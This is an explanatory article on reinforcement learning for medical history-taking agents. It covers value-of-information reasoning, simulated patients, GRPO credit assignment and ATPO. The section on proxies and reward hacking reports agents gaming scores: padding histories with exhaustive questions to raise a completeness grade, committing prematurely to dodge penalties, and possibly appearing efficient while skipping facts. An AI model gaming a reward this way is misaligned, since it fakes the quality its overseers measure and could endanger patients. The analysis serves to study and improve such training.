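# Training medical dialogue agents to gather information with reinforcement learning: reward design and its failures

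## Why asking questions is a separate skill from answering them

A medical dialogue agent is a computer program, now usually a large language model, that talks with a patient, takes a history and arrives at a diagnosis or a recommendation. In reinforcement learning, the program attempts a task many times, a scoring rule grades each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. Since 2025, several research groups have used this method to teach agents how to question patients, mostly simulated ones. They did this because studies have repeatedly found that language models with very high scores on written medical examinations do noticeably worse when they have to obtain the facts of the case themselves.

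An exam question gives the patient's age, complaint, history and findings in a short vignette, and the candidate has to recognise what it describes. In a consultation, the patient says "my lips are really swollen" and the clinician has to gather the rest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) divides the job into deciding what to ask, when to stop asking and which action to take. Exams mainly test the choice of action.

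### The size of the gap

The benchmark CRAFT-MD presents the same cases both as vignettes and as conversations with a simulated patient. In *ResidencyRL*, a Google project, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on it before training the model themselves. When the model had to name the diagnosis in its own words, its accuracy fell from 81.3% with the full vignette to 58.1% when it had to question the patient first. With multiple-choice options, accuracy fell less, from 94.2% to 82.4%, presumably because a list of four diseases hints at what to ask.

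The model has the same medical knowledge in both conditions, so the loss must arise in the conversation. The model may never obtain the decisive facts, or it may obtain them but fail to combine them from a dozen scattered replies. A further condition, in which the model diagnoses from a tidy written summary of what the patient revealed, helps to separate these explanations. In multiple choice, Gemini scored 83.5% from the summary, barely above its 82.4% in conversation and far below its 94.2% from the vignette. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from facts the model never obtained.

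Older models show the same pattern. Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* and found that GPT-4's free-response accuracy fell from 48.6% to 26.4% in conversation. Summarizing the conversation raised it only to 27.2%. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports a similar drop on neurosurgical board questions. Some of the gap, however, comes from the format rather than the questioning. One vignette that Johri and colleagues use as an illustration includes the detail that a rash's blisters withstood light pressure but broke under firmer pressure, which few patients would know, let alone mention.

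### A consultation as a decision process

Reinforcement learning has standard terms for this kind of problem. The *state* is everything true of the patient that bears on the decision, whether or not anyone has mentioned it. In *EvoClinician* (2026), which builds a diagnostic task from real clinical cases, the state is the complete case file. An *observation* is the part of the state that the agent receives at a given turn, such as the opening complaint, an answer or a test result. An *action* is what the agent does next, such as asking a question, ordering a test or committing to a diagnosis. The *policy* is the language model in training, seen as a rule for choosing the next message or action from the conversation so far. An *episode* is one complete simulated consultation, from the opening complaint to the final decision. The *reward* is the number the scoring rule assigns to what the agent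 did.

The usual mathematical form for acting on hidden facts is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) writes a consultation out as the tuple ⟨S, O, A, P, Ω, r, ρ₀, H⟩. Here S, O and A are the sets of possible states, observations and actions, ρ₀ supplies the starting state of the case, and H caps the number of turns. At turn t the agent receives an observation oₜ, drawn from a distribution Ω(· | sₜ) that depends on the hidden state sₜ. Then

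aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ),  sₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | sₜ, aₜ),  rₜ = r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁).

The policy π chooses each action aₜ using only the visible history hₜ. The rule P determines the next state, and the function r gives the reward, which may depend on facts hidden from the policy, such as the true diagnosis. The episode ends when the agent gives a diagnosis, declines to give one, or reaches the turn limit. Training adjusts π to increase the average total reward per episode.

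An ideal agent would also keep a *belief*, a probability for each condition the patient might have, and update it by Bayes' rule after every answer, as *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue* (2025) describes. The new probability of a condition is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability that a patient with that condition would give that answer. A language model doesn't keep an explicit list of these probabilities, so it has to rely on whatever it computes from the transcript instead.

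### What a question is worth

The *value of information* of a question is the average amount by which its answer improves the final decision, before subtracting any penalty for asking.

Suppose that one in ten patients with a certain complaint has an emergency and the other nine are well. The agent can send a patient home or to hospital. A well patient sent home scores 1, and a well patient sent to hospital scores 0.6, for the wasted trip. An emergency sent to hospital scores 1 and an emergency sent home scores −5. Without asking anything, the agent can expect these scores:

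- Home: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4
- Hospital: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64

So it should send everybody to hospital, for an average of 0.64. Now it can ask one question, to which 90% of emergency patients answer yes (sensitivity 0.9) and 80% of well patients answer no (specificity 0.8).

| Answer | Share with an emergency | Share who are well | Best decision | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
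| Yes | 0.09 | 0.18 | Hospital | 0.09 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.198 |
| No | 0.01 | 0.72 | Home | 0.01 × (−5) + 0.72 × 1 = 0.670 |

The two contributions add up to 0.868, so the question is worth 0.868 − 0.64 = 0.228. Murphy and Saenz subtract only 0.03 per question in their simulated clinics, so the agent should clearly ask. The gain comes entirely from the 72% of patients who are well and can now go home. The 0.228 already includes the loss from the 1% of patients who have an emergency, answer no and also go home.

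A question has value only if its answer can change the decision. With these scores, home and hospital are equally good when the probability of an emergency is 6.25%. The question above takes the probability from 10% to 33% after a yes and to 1.4% after a no, so a no changes the decision from hospital to home. A weaker question, with a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.7, takes it to 16% after a yes and 7.4% after a no, so the patient goes to hospital either way. The weaker question therefore has no value, even though it yields some information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the patient's condition.

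In 1975, the physicians Pauker and Kassirer described the threshold probability of disease that separates treating from not treating. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* concludes from their model that a test is useful only if its result is likely to influence how the doctor manages the patient. Pauker and Kassirer later added two more thresholds, which are explained in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. Below the lower one, the doctor should rule the disease out without testing, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. For the stronger question in the example, these two thresholds are about 1.5% and 35%, before including any penalty for asking.

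These calculations look only one question ahead. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) likewise defines a question's value by assuming that the agent acts as soon as it has the answer, then subtracts a penalty for asking. This can undervalue a question that is useful only as part of a sequence. For the patient who has just answered no, whose probability is now 1.4%, a second question of the same accuracy about an independent sign has no value alone, because even a yes would raise the probability only to 5.9%, just below the threshold. But a plan to ask the second question, and a third like it if the second answer is yes, is worth about 0.051, against an expected penalty of 0.036. An agent that evaluates each question separately would wrongly stop here, which is a good reason to train on whole episodes.

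### Why copying transcripts does not directly teach the trade-off

The obvious way to teach a model to ask questions is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce the doctor's next message in transcripts of good consultations. This works well for format and manner, but the training signal measures only how closely the model's text matches the transcript. It includes neither the −5 for a missed emergency nor the penalty for asking a question. Failing to reproduce the one question that would have caught the emergency can therefore add no more to the training loss than failing to reproduce a pleasantry of the same length.

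A transcript also records only the questions the doctor asked and the replies the patient gave. The value of a question depends on what the doctor would have done with the opposite reply, and on whether stopping two questions earlier would have worked as well, neither of which is in the transcript. In reinforcement learning, the agent makes some of these comparisons by running the same case several times and seeing which attempts score better.

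Murphy and Saenz write that supervised tuning can teach protocols and examples of desirable conversations but does not directly optimise the choice between gathering more evidence and making a decision. Liévin and colleagues seem to overstate the limitation when they hold that turn-by-turn supervision "cannot" teach an agent when to move from history-taking to investigation. If an ideal questioner produced the transcripts, an agent that copied them would copy the trade-off too. Murphy and Saenz themselves report a model that already gathered evidence carefully after supervised training on synthetic dialogues. They could generate such dialogues because they had built the patients and knew every probability. But nobody has an ideal questioner for real medicine, and transcripts of real doctors reflect habit and time pressure as well as skill.

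Developers can also train the decision to stop separately from the questioning. In *CaRT* (2025), one small model asks the questions and never ends the conversation, while a second model learns to recognise when the conversation contains enough information for a diagnosis. The second model's choices of when to stop led to more correct diagnoses than stopping after any fixed number of questions.

### Symptom checkers before language models

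Researchers applied reinforcement learning to medical questioning well before they had capable language models. In *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018) used 710 patient records from a Chinese online health service, covering four childhood illnesses. Their agent could ask about any of 67 symptoms, and a simulated patient replied true, false or not sure. The agent recorded each symptom as 1 if present, −1 if absent, −2 if the patient was not sure and 0 if not yet mentioned. The reward was 44 points for a correct diagnosis and −22 for failure, with 1 point deducted every turn. Ignoring the discount that training applied to later rewards, one more question increased the expected total reward if it raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by more than one in 66, or about 1.5 percentage points.

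The trained agent diagnosed 65% of its simulated patients correctly in about five turns, while an agent following hand-written rules diagnosed 23% correctly in seventeen. Two ordinary classifiers that asked no questions provide a more useful comparison. One saw only the symptoms in the patient's opening report and reached 59%, and the other saw every symptom on record and reached 71%. The agent therefore achieved about half of the improvement possible from asking questions. Even with only four possible diseases, an agent that had to ask about symptoms was less accurate than a classifier that was given all of them.

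Fixed lists of questions scale badly because every new disease brings new symptoms to ask about. *Task-oriented Dialogue System for Automatic Disease Diagnosis via Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by splitting the policy into two levels. *Automated Medical History Taking in Primary Care* (Guo, 2022), a master's thesis, compares single-level and two-level policies on simulated records. The single policy ranked the right disease first in 23.1% of cases, and the two-level one, which has a lower policy for each medical specialty, did so in 45.4%. Describing each symptom more fully, with its nature, its duration and what brings it on, raised the two-level figure to 71.8%, because yes-or-no answers had left out much of what patients could say.

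By then some researchers also doubted that a correct diagnosis in few questions was the right target. In 2022 Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues argued in *Towards Trustworthy Automatic Diagnosis Systems by Emulating Doctors' Reasoning* that doctors would not trust a system that ignored the way they work. Their agent still chose from a fixed list of questions, plus one action that ended the interview, and each question reduced its reward. But it produced a differential diagnosis, a short list of plausible diseases with a probability for each, and its reward already depended on how it questioned the patient as well as on its answer. Early in the interview it received more reward for questions that shifted those probabilities, and later for questions that brought them closer to the correct differential. A further reward encouraged it to rule out severe diseases that were not in the correct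 differential.

In all these systems a question was an entry on a list. The system of Liu and colleagues learned which entry to pick and used templates for the wording, a limitation that *End-to-End Knowledge-Routed Relational Dialogue System for Automatic Diagnosis* (2019) criticised soon afterwards. With a language model, the action becomes a whole utterance, as *Doctor-R1* (2025) defines it, so phrasing starts to matter. In one *ResidencyRL* training case, a woman with swollen lips mentions only "a blood pressure pill" when the agent asks what medicines she takes. The diagnosis depends on knowing that the pill is lisinopril, which can cause this kind of swelling, but she names it only if the agent asks for the name. A symptom checker with an entry for blood pressure medicine would have recorded "true" without asking which one she takes.

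Free conversation makes training harder. With a fixed list of questions and three possible answers, a designer can estimate how often each disease produces each answer and calculate the value of each question. No table of sensitivities exists for a free-form question such as "does it feel tight or itchy?" Grading is also harder, because a correct diagnosis written in free text may go by several names and there is no answer key for a good history. In 2026, Murphy and Saenz went back to fixed lists of yes-or-no findings so that they could compute the best line of questioning and compare their agents with it. Most other groups have kept free conversation and accepted a score that only approximates what they want.

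### Proxies and reward hacking

Such a score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the quality they want. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward in ways that do not improve, or that harm, the quality its designers meant it to measure. The agent need not intend this, because training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, even a useless one.

*ResidencyRL* bases part of its reward on a grade for the completeness of the history, including the patient's medicines, social circumstances and exposure to infection. Completeness is a proxy for the thoroughness of a good clinician, who asks about travel because the fever might be malaria. Liévin and colleagues report that without some control on conversation length, the agent lists symptoms exhaustively instead of asking questions that test a hypothesis. This is probably because each extra question may raise the completeness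 grade and none is penalized. They added a penalty that starts at 0.1 when a conversation reaches 30 turns and rises to 1.0 at 40, on a reward that runs from −3 to 3. The trained agent still tends to use close to 30 turns. Penalizing questions can also cause *premature commitment*, in which the agent avoids the penalty by deciding before it has the findings it needs.

A rising score does not show whether an agent is gathering information better or exploiting the scoring rules. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) counts what agents looked up in 142 test cases, before and after training. Training with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same case and reinforces those above the group's average, cut an agent's queries by 4.65 a case and the distinct clinical facts it retrieved by 2.09. Yet its score for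 information gathering rose by 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 5. Under another algorithm, GDPO, queries rose by 2.22, distinct facts by 2.65 and the score by 0.83. The scoring rules favoured facts relevant to the decision and penalised redundant queries, so both agents may have improved, the first by dropping unnecessary queries and the second by finding facts it had previously missed. The first may instead have learned to appear efficient while missing facts that mattered. The averages cannot distinguish these explanations, so someone would have to check which facts the agent stopped retrieving and whether the treatment plan depended on them.

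## The simulated patient the agent trains on

An agent can exploit the *simulated patient* it trains on as well as the scoring rules. The simulated patient is a program that answers the agent's questions from a hidden case record. It is usually a language model with the record in its prompt. Developers need such a program because training runs the same case several times with different questions, which isn't possible with a real patient.

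In practice, the simulator also determines which questions count as good. Training reinforces any question that gets the decisive fact from the simulator, whether or not it would have worked on a person.

### The record and the rules for revealing it

The simplest record is a list of facts. *ProMed* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2025) creates these lists by splitting exam questions into single facts, such as one symptom or one laboratory result. The agent starts with only the patient's chief complaint in cases from MedQA, a set of US medical exam questions, and with half of the facts in cases from CMB, a Chinese benchmark. It has to get the rest by questioning the patient, played by the language model Qwen2.5-72B.

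The model playing the patient needs instructions on how to behave as well as a list of facts, because language models can be unnaturally helpful in this role. *Doctor-R1* warns of simulated patients that disclose everything at once, invent symptoms or reveal that they are AIs. Its prompt therefore instructs the patient to stay in character, hesitate, show emotion and give the important facts gradually.

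Liévin and colleagues use more detailed rules. Their patient, played by Gemini 3.5 Flash, volunteers the main complaint and any worries or questions that the case supplies. It reveals its medical history and medicines only when the agent asks directly about that topic. If the agent asks several questions in one message, the patient should answer only the first, in fewer than about 50 words. The patient's vocabulary depends on its health literacy, so one patient reports taking "atenolol 50 mg" and another "the little white heart pill". A disagreeable patient challenges the clinician, and an anxious one amplifies the symptoms. A score from 1 to 5 for conversational effort covers replies ranging from single words to orderly medical narratives.

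For example, the woman with swollen lips from the previous section is 33, as agreeable as the scale allows, quiet, and at effort level 2. The "critical hidden information" in her record is that she started taking lisinopril two weeks ago. She reveals this if the agent asks for the drug's name or class, but not if it asks a general question such as "anything else I should know?"

In the training episode that Liévin and colleagues print, the agent first rules out trouble with breathing and swallowing. It then asks about prescriptions, particularly blood pressure medicines, and the patient mentions her pill. The agent asks for the exact name and how long she has been taking it, and she says she has taken lisinopril for about two weeks. The agent diagnoses angioedema (swelling beneath the skin) caused by lisinopril and plans to stop the drug and send her to an emergency department.

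Her reply also breaks the rule that she should answer only the first question when the agent asks two. She answers both here, as she did earlier when the agent asked which lip was swollen and how it felt. Later in the same conversation she follows the rule several times. Instructions in a prompt make a behaviour likely but don't guarantee it.

### Where the cases come from

Liévin and colleagues generated about 57,000 cases. They sampled each patient's age, sex, ethnicity, location and personality, largely from US statistics, and drew the complaint with equal probability from a list of 81. Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote the case, including the history, the medicines, the true diagnosis and a ranked list of alternative diagnoses. To keep the symptoms consistent with the disease, it used findings from DDXPlus, a public dataset for automatic diagnosis. A separate model call accepted, corrected or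 rejected each case, for example when the patient was an impossible age for the disease. Finally, the researchers removed near-duplicates.

Most of these cases are ordinary online consultations. In 5,000 of them, however, the correct diagnosis depends on a fact that the patient withholds. There are four kinds:

| Kind of fact | Example | How it changes the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Social and lifestyle | Substance use | Explains what looks like a panic disorder |
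| Medication specifics | The "antibiotic" was a fluoroquinolone | Points to tendon damage from the drug |
| Character of the symptom | The headache began like a thunderclap | Suggests bleeding around the brain instead of a migraine |
| Exposure | Travel to a region with malaria | Suggests malaria instead of an ordinary virus |

Each case specifies a hidden fact, the question that should lead the patient to reveal it, and the likely diseases with and without that fact. The designers have therefore built a question with a high value of information into each case.

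In another 2,583 cases, the patient is actively difficult. In one type, the patient has an emergency but plays down the symptoms, blames something harmless and resists going to hospital. Other types test whether the agent prescribes safely, recognises abuse or checks a patient's age. A difficulty level sets how strongly the patient resists. At level 1 the patient gives in after one direct question, while at level 3 the patient keeps up the deception for several turns, deflects even direct questions and yields only to persistent, empathetic probing.

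### Checking what the patient says

Before each reply, Liévin and colleagues' patient model picks out the questions in the agent's message, consults the record and drafts an answer. It checks the draft for eleven types of failure, such as showing more knowledge than the patient would plausibly have or being too cooperative. Its input excludes the agent's private reasoning and the grading criteria, so it cannot inadvertently confirm a diagnosis the agent has not stated. But the same model writes and checks the reply in a single call, so a misreading of the record could easily survive the check.

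*Doctor-R1* checks whole dialogues after they end. A simple text filter catches phrases such as "As a large language model", and a model judge scores how well the patient followed its instructions. Together they discarded 13.82% of the simulated dialogues. In one of these, the agent suggested that a man's dizziness might be benign positional vertigo, a common inner ear disorder. The patient immediately accepted the diagnosis as fact and kept repeating it. Training on such dialogues could teach an agent that patients accept whatever it proposes.

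The filter also passed a dialogue that looks doubtful. The patient has stomach cancer and has been vomiting blood, which she must not mention until the agent asks about it specifically. When the agent asks whether she has noticed blood in her stool, she answers "Yeah", then mentions weight loss and several episodes of vomiting blood. *Doctor-R1* presents this as a success because the patient waited for a relevant question. But the agent had not asked about vomiting or weight, and her "yeah" leaves it unclear whether there was blood in her stool. An agent that learns from this dialogue gets credit for finding something it did not ask about. The rejection rate does not measure how many dialogues like this one remain in the training data.

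### How an agent can come to depend on the simulator

The patients in these systems almost always tell the truth in the end. Even a level 3 patient yields to enough probing, so an agent can learn that persistence works and that the final answer is reliable. Real patients also forget, confuse dates and misunderstand what their doctors told them, and probing can't fix that. A careful clinician might rephrase a question and ask it again, but Liévin and colleagues' reward penalizes repeated questions. Such training could plausibly produce an agent that is too trusting, though this is an inference from the design.

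There is better evidence that a patient's manner can change a model's accuracy even when the facts stay the same. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) tested six models from 2024 on 1,273 exam cases. The simulated patient either gave an even-handed account or insisted on a wrong diagnosis, stressing whatever seemed to support it but still including the contrary facts. With the insistent patient, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8% for GPT-4o and from 64.0% to 25.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is no better than guessing among four options. Most of the models' scores recovered considerably when a separate reasoning model made the diagnosis from the conversation record, so the conversations often contained the necessary facts. The study did not involve reinforcement learning, but it shows that a score earned with cooperative patients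 may not carry over to stubborn ones.

Disclosure triggers can also reward a set phrasing. An agent that asks for the exact name of every medicine will pass the lip-swelling case without suspecting lisinopril. The habit is a good one here, but many people do not know what their blood pressure pill is called, and a clinician would then ask them to fetch the box or call the pharmacy. If simulated patients always supply the name on request, the agent has no incentive to learn that next step. The four kinds of withheld fact also match the four topics on which Liévin and colleagues grade the history, so an agent could obtain the facts and score well by following a fixed checklist. It is hard to tell from their agent's scores whether it has learned a checklist or asks these questions because it suspects something.

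No record covers everything, so the simulator must sometimes make up answers. When the agent asked the woman with swollen lips about recent dental work, which her printed record does not mention, she said she had had none. Such a "no" is usually harmless, but an invented "yes" can suggest a diagnosis other than the recorded one, and the agent then loses reward even though it reasoned correctly from the patient's answers.

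Ding and colleagues partially measured this effect. They trained an agent on MedQA, then tested it with several simulated patients. One version added a fact-checker to catch invented answers, and another gave the patients personalities based on the Myers-Briggs types. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were correct.

| Simulated patient | MedQA | CMB |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, the default | 55.6 | 45.5 |
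| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.8 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5 | 57.2 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, plain | 56.2 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-32B with fact-checker | 59.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-32B with personalities | 58.2 | 44.3 |

The fact-checker raised accuracy by 2.8 points on MedQA and 0.8 on CMB, which suggests that the plain simulator sometimes misled the agent. But adding personalities also raised the MedQA score, by 1.9 points, without giving the patient any new facts. Perhaps some personalities made the patients more talkative. Chance may also explain part of both gains, since the default MedQA result has a margin of 1.3 points either way.

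The scores vary little across the simulators, and Ding and colleagues conclude that their method does not depend on a particular simulator design during training. That seems too strong, because they tested an agent that had already finished training. Their results show that the agent can cope with unfamiliar simulated patients, at least when the facts of the cases stay the same, but not what it would have learned from a worse simulator.

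Another concern is that models from one family often fill every role. Liévin and colleagues use Gemini models to write and check the cases, play the patient, grade the consultation and serve as the agent. In *Doctor-R1*, the agent, the patient and the judge that supplies the reward all start from Qwen3-8B. Models from one family probably share some errors, which scores from within the system cannot reveal. For example, if Gemini overestimates how often a disease takes its textbook form, it will write too many textbook cases, the agent will expect them and the judge will score the agent well for doing so.

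On AgentClinic and CRAFT-MD, simulators built by other groups, training raised the Gemini agent's diagnostic accuracy by 1.6 to 6.5 percentage points when it had to question the patient. On the researchers' own cases, the gains were 2 points with ordinary patients and 7 with adversarial ones. The improvement therefore does not seem to disappear outside the training simulator, but none of the outside gains was statistically significant. The tests also cannot separate the effect of using one model family from other differences between the benchmarks.

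The mix of cases also matters, because the value of a question depends on how common the diseases are. In the worked example in the previous section, one patient in ten had an emergency and the stronger question was worth 0.228. If only one in a hundred had an emergency, a yes to that question would raise the probability of an emergency to 4.3%, which is below the 6.25% threshold for sending someone to hospital. The agent should then send everyone home whatever they answer, so the question is worth nothing. Liévin and colleagues draw all 81 complaints equally often, and cases with a decisive withheld fact make up 15% of their training mixture. An agent trained on this mix may ask too many questions, or the wrong ones, in a clinic with a different mix.

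### Whether varied and adversarial patients help

The usual reply to these concerns is to vary the simulated patients so much that the agent can't earn more reward by exploiting any single quirk of the simulator. Liévin and colleagues point out that robots have learned useful skills in imperfect simulations. Roboticists often vary the simulation for this reason. An agent trained on terse, anxious and deceitful patients cannot rely on one style of answer, and it learns from adversarial patients that the first answer may be false.

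The argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. After training, the agent missed a warning sign in 31.5% of new adversarial cases, down from 45.5%. Training used the same case-generating pipeline and the same kind of patient simulator, so the result mainly shows that the agent got better at handling this sort of difficult patient. Liévin and colleagues write only that the adversarial cases "coincide with" the improvement. Those cases made up 2% of the training mixture, and practice on the other 98% may have produced much of the gain.

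In a separate evaluation, a Gemini-based patient replayed cases that clinicians had designed, and other clinicians who read the simulated encounters judged 99 of 100 realistic. But a transcript can read naturally even if real patients would withhold different facts, or withhold them more often.

*Doctor-R1* reports that its average score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, rose from 29.54 with 10,000 simulated patients to 36.29 with 100,000. Adding patients increases both variety and the amount of training, and the comparison does not separate the two. The 10,000-patient result is also doubtful, because all four scores listed for it are identical to those the paper gives elsewhere for supervised fine-tuning alone.

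The *ProMed* result is the most direct evidence that an agent can cope with a change of simulator, but it gives little support to the argument for training on varied patients. Ding and colleagues used plain Qwen2.5-72B as their standard patient, and the agent did at least as well on MedQA when the patients had personalities. A fairer test of the argument would be to train two agents on the same cases, one with plain patients and one with varied and adversarial patients, and then compare them on patients that were new to both.

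## Learning from whole conversations

Most recent systems, including *Doctor-R1* and that of Liévin and colleagues, are trained with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same case. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the algorithm for mathematics problems, where each attempt is a single written answer. In medical dialogue, each attempt is a whole conversation, so it is much harder to tell which part earned the reward.

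### One training step

The agent first consults the same simulated patient several times. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the conversations differ. The scoring rule gives each finished conversation a reward, and GRPO converts the rewards into *advantages*, which measure how much better or worse each conversation did than the group's average. For conversation i in a group of G,

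Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

where rᵢ is the conversation's reward and std is the standard deviation.

Suppose four consultations with the woman with swollen lips receive rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is √0.045, or about 0.212. The best consultation has an advantage of 0.3 / 0.212, or about +1.41, the middle two have 0 and the worst has about −1.41.

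Training then makes what the agent wrote in the best conversation more likely and what it wrote in the worst less likely. It adjusts the probability of each *token*, a word or piece of a word, given everything before it. Two mechanisms keep the changes small. A change in a token's probability no longer improves the training objective once it passes a set ratio, and a penalty grows as the policy moves away from a reference model, usually the one training started from.

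The update must cover only the tokens that the agent wrote, not the patient's replies, which come from the simulator. *Selective Rollout* (2026), a paper on training agents that act over many turns, describes a mask that marks the agent's tokens and excludes the rest from the update. The agent's next message still depends on the patient's replies. Without the mask, training would treat a patient's reply such as "It is lisinopril" as something the agent had chosen to write, and could teach the agent to invent the patient's lines. *Selective Rollout* also reports that training without the mask becomes unstable when the environment produces unexpected text.

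GRPO takes less compute than an older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation). PPO trains a second model, the *critic*, to predict the final reward from any point in an attempt, and the critic is typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead of the critic's prediction.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify trivial differences in score. Four consultations that score 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 get exactly the same advantages as the four above, so if a model judge's scores vary by 0.01 through noise alone, GRPO trains on that noise as strongly as on real differences. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a proposal to drop the division. But cases on which nearly every attempt failed then count for less, and the rare successes on those cases may be the most useful to learn from.

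### Which question earned the reward

GRPO gives every token the agent wrote in a conversation the same advantage. In the lip-swelling consultation, the agent asked about smoking, alcohol and drugs after it had already learned about the lisinopril. If the reward depends only on the diagnosis and this is the conversation with an advantage of +1.41, training reinforces the wasted question about smoking as strongly as the question that revealed the lisinopril. If the agent learns about the lisinopril but still gets the diagnosis wrong, training discourages the good question along with the wrong diagnosis.

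Over many groups these errors tend to cancel, because useless questions turn up in bad conversations as well as good ones. He, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*. If the reward for a whole response is the sum of the unknown true rewards of its tokens, it can give an estimate of the ideal update that is correct on average, although coarse credit makes the estimate noisier.

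The noise can be severe, though. If a question raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 50% to 60%, and half of a group of 32 consultations include it, the difference in success rates between the two halves has a standard error of about 17.5 percentage points. The question would therefore look harmful in more than one group in five. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take about 400 consultations. Even perfect averaging would not remove a useless question that carries no penalty, because asking it does not lower the expected reward.

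Longer conversations make this worse because more questions share one score. Liévin and colleagues list several earlier systems trained with GRPO on conversations of at most 12 turns, while text consultations in one research system averaged about 21. Their agent can send up to 60 messages and make up to 8 tool calls, and it still improved with GRPO. However, their reward covers many parts of the consultation, so two attempts with the same diagnosis can receive different scores. Baichuan-M3, another system they describe, reduces the problem by splitting the consultation into four stages with separate rewards.

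*DeepSeekMath* includes a variant of GRPO for rewards given after each step. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from its own step onwards, so later mistakes lower it but earlier successes have no effect on it. This method requires a score for each step, such as a reward for informative questions.

### The supervised warm start

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model already produces at least occasionally. If the agent asks the decisive question in 1 conversation in 20, a group of 32 attempts has an 81% chance of including it. If it asks in 1 conversation in 1,000, the chance is 3%. When every attempt in a group fails in the same way, the rewards are equal, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the case. In *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide to this kind of training, Verma (2026) tells readers whose reward stays at zero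 to check the variation within groups first.

Some medical models ask hardly any questions. In *Note2Chat*, Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well HuatuoGPT-o1-8B takes a patient's history. Its conversations averaged two turns and uncovered 0.1% of the relevant findings. A group of such conversations would contain almost no questioning to reinforce.

*World Feedback for Clinical Agents* (2026) found the same obstacle in tasks such as checking a laboratory value and placing the correct order. Before training, Qwen3-8B never succeeded at 10 of the 20 task types, so reinforcement learning had no successes to reinforce in those types. Reinforcement learning alone reached 18.2%, compared with 34.1% for supervised fine-tuning on rule-based examples.

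The usual solution is to start with brief supervised fine-tuning. *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) fine-tunes on 1,000 dialogues with added reasoning, then switches to GRPO with a simulated patient. In *ATPO*, Cao, Bai and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro play both doctor and patient and kept 1,269 dialogues that ended in the correct answer. Fine-tuning on these raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on interactive MedQA cases from 46.0% to 53.8%.

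More imitation did not help. When Cao and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on successful dialogues that GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro generated from a pool of 14,256 cases, its accuracy was 53.3% and 51.5%, respectively. They conclude that the warm start mainly teaches the format of asking and answering. Results from their smallest model support this. Fine-tuning lowered its accuracy on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical exam questions, from 32.4% to 28.1%, but subsequent reinforcement learning raised it to 39.9%. A warm start can therefore be useful even when it makes the model's answers worse, because it gets the model to ask questions that reinforcement learning can then compare. It can also teach the model unwanted behavior, and Murphy and Saenz have tested whether reinforcement learning can correct a biased warm start.

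### Comparing alternative questions with ATPO

Adaptive tree policy optimization (ATPO) addresses credit assignment by trying several messages from the same point in a conversation. The agent receives the answer options and an exam case with most of the facts removed. It may ask up to seven questions before choosing an answer. A correct answer earns 3 points, a wrong one 0 and a badly formatted one −1.

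The agent drafts four alternative messages from the opening information. The simulated patient replies to each question, and each reply starts a new branch of a tree. A critic predicts the final reward at every point in the tree. The advantage of a question is the critic's prediction after the patient's reply minus its prediction before the question.

In the lip-swelling case, suppose the critic first predicts 1.5 points, equivalent to an even chance of earning 3. If asking for the drug's name raises the prediction to 2.4, that question's advantage is +0.9. If asking about smoking leaves the prediction at 1.5, that question's advantage is 0, even when the conversation ends in the correct diagnosis. GRPO would give both questions the same advantage.

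A tree with four branches at each of seven questions would have more than 16,000 endings, so ATPO branches only where more exploration seems worthwhile. It measures this with

U₁ = |V − mean(Q₁, …, Q₄)|,  U₂ = variance(Q₁, …, Q₄),  U = 0.3U₁ + 0.7U₂.

V is the critic's current prediction, and each Q is its prediction after one of the four messages, plus any immediate reward. U₁ is large when the critic's current prediction differs from its predictions one turn later, which suggests that it needs more data. U₂ is large when the choice of message seems to matter. For V = 1.5 and Q values of 2.4, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.0, U₁ is 0.1 and U₂ is 0.255. If all four Q values are 1.5, both are zero.

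The algorithm rescales U against earlier values and keeps all four branches if the rescaled value is above a threshold. Otherwise it usually keeps one at random, but occasionally keeps all four for variety. Once the tree has 128 branches, it stops splitting and plays every conversation to the end. The average result of the branches below each point is then the critic's training target.

Early messages belong to many branches, so ATPO divides their weight in the policy update by the number of branches that share them. When Cao and colleagues removed this correction, the policy's choices became increasingly random. When they also applied it to the critic's training, the critic deteriorated and the agent went back to answering without asking questions.

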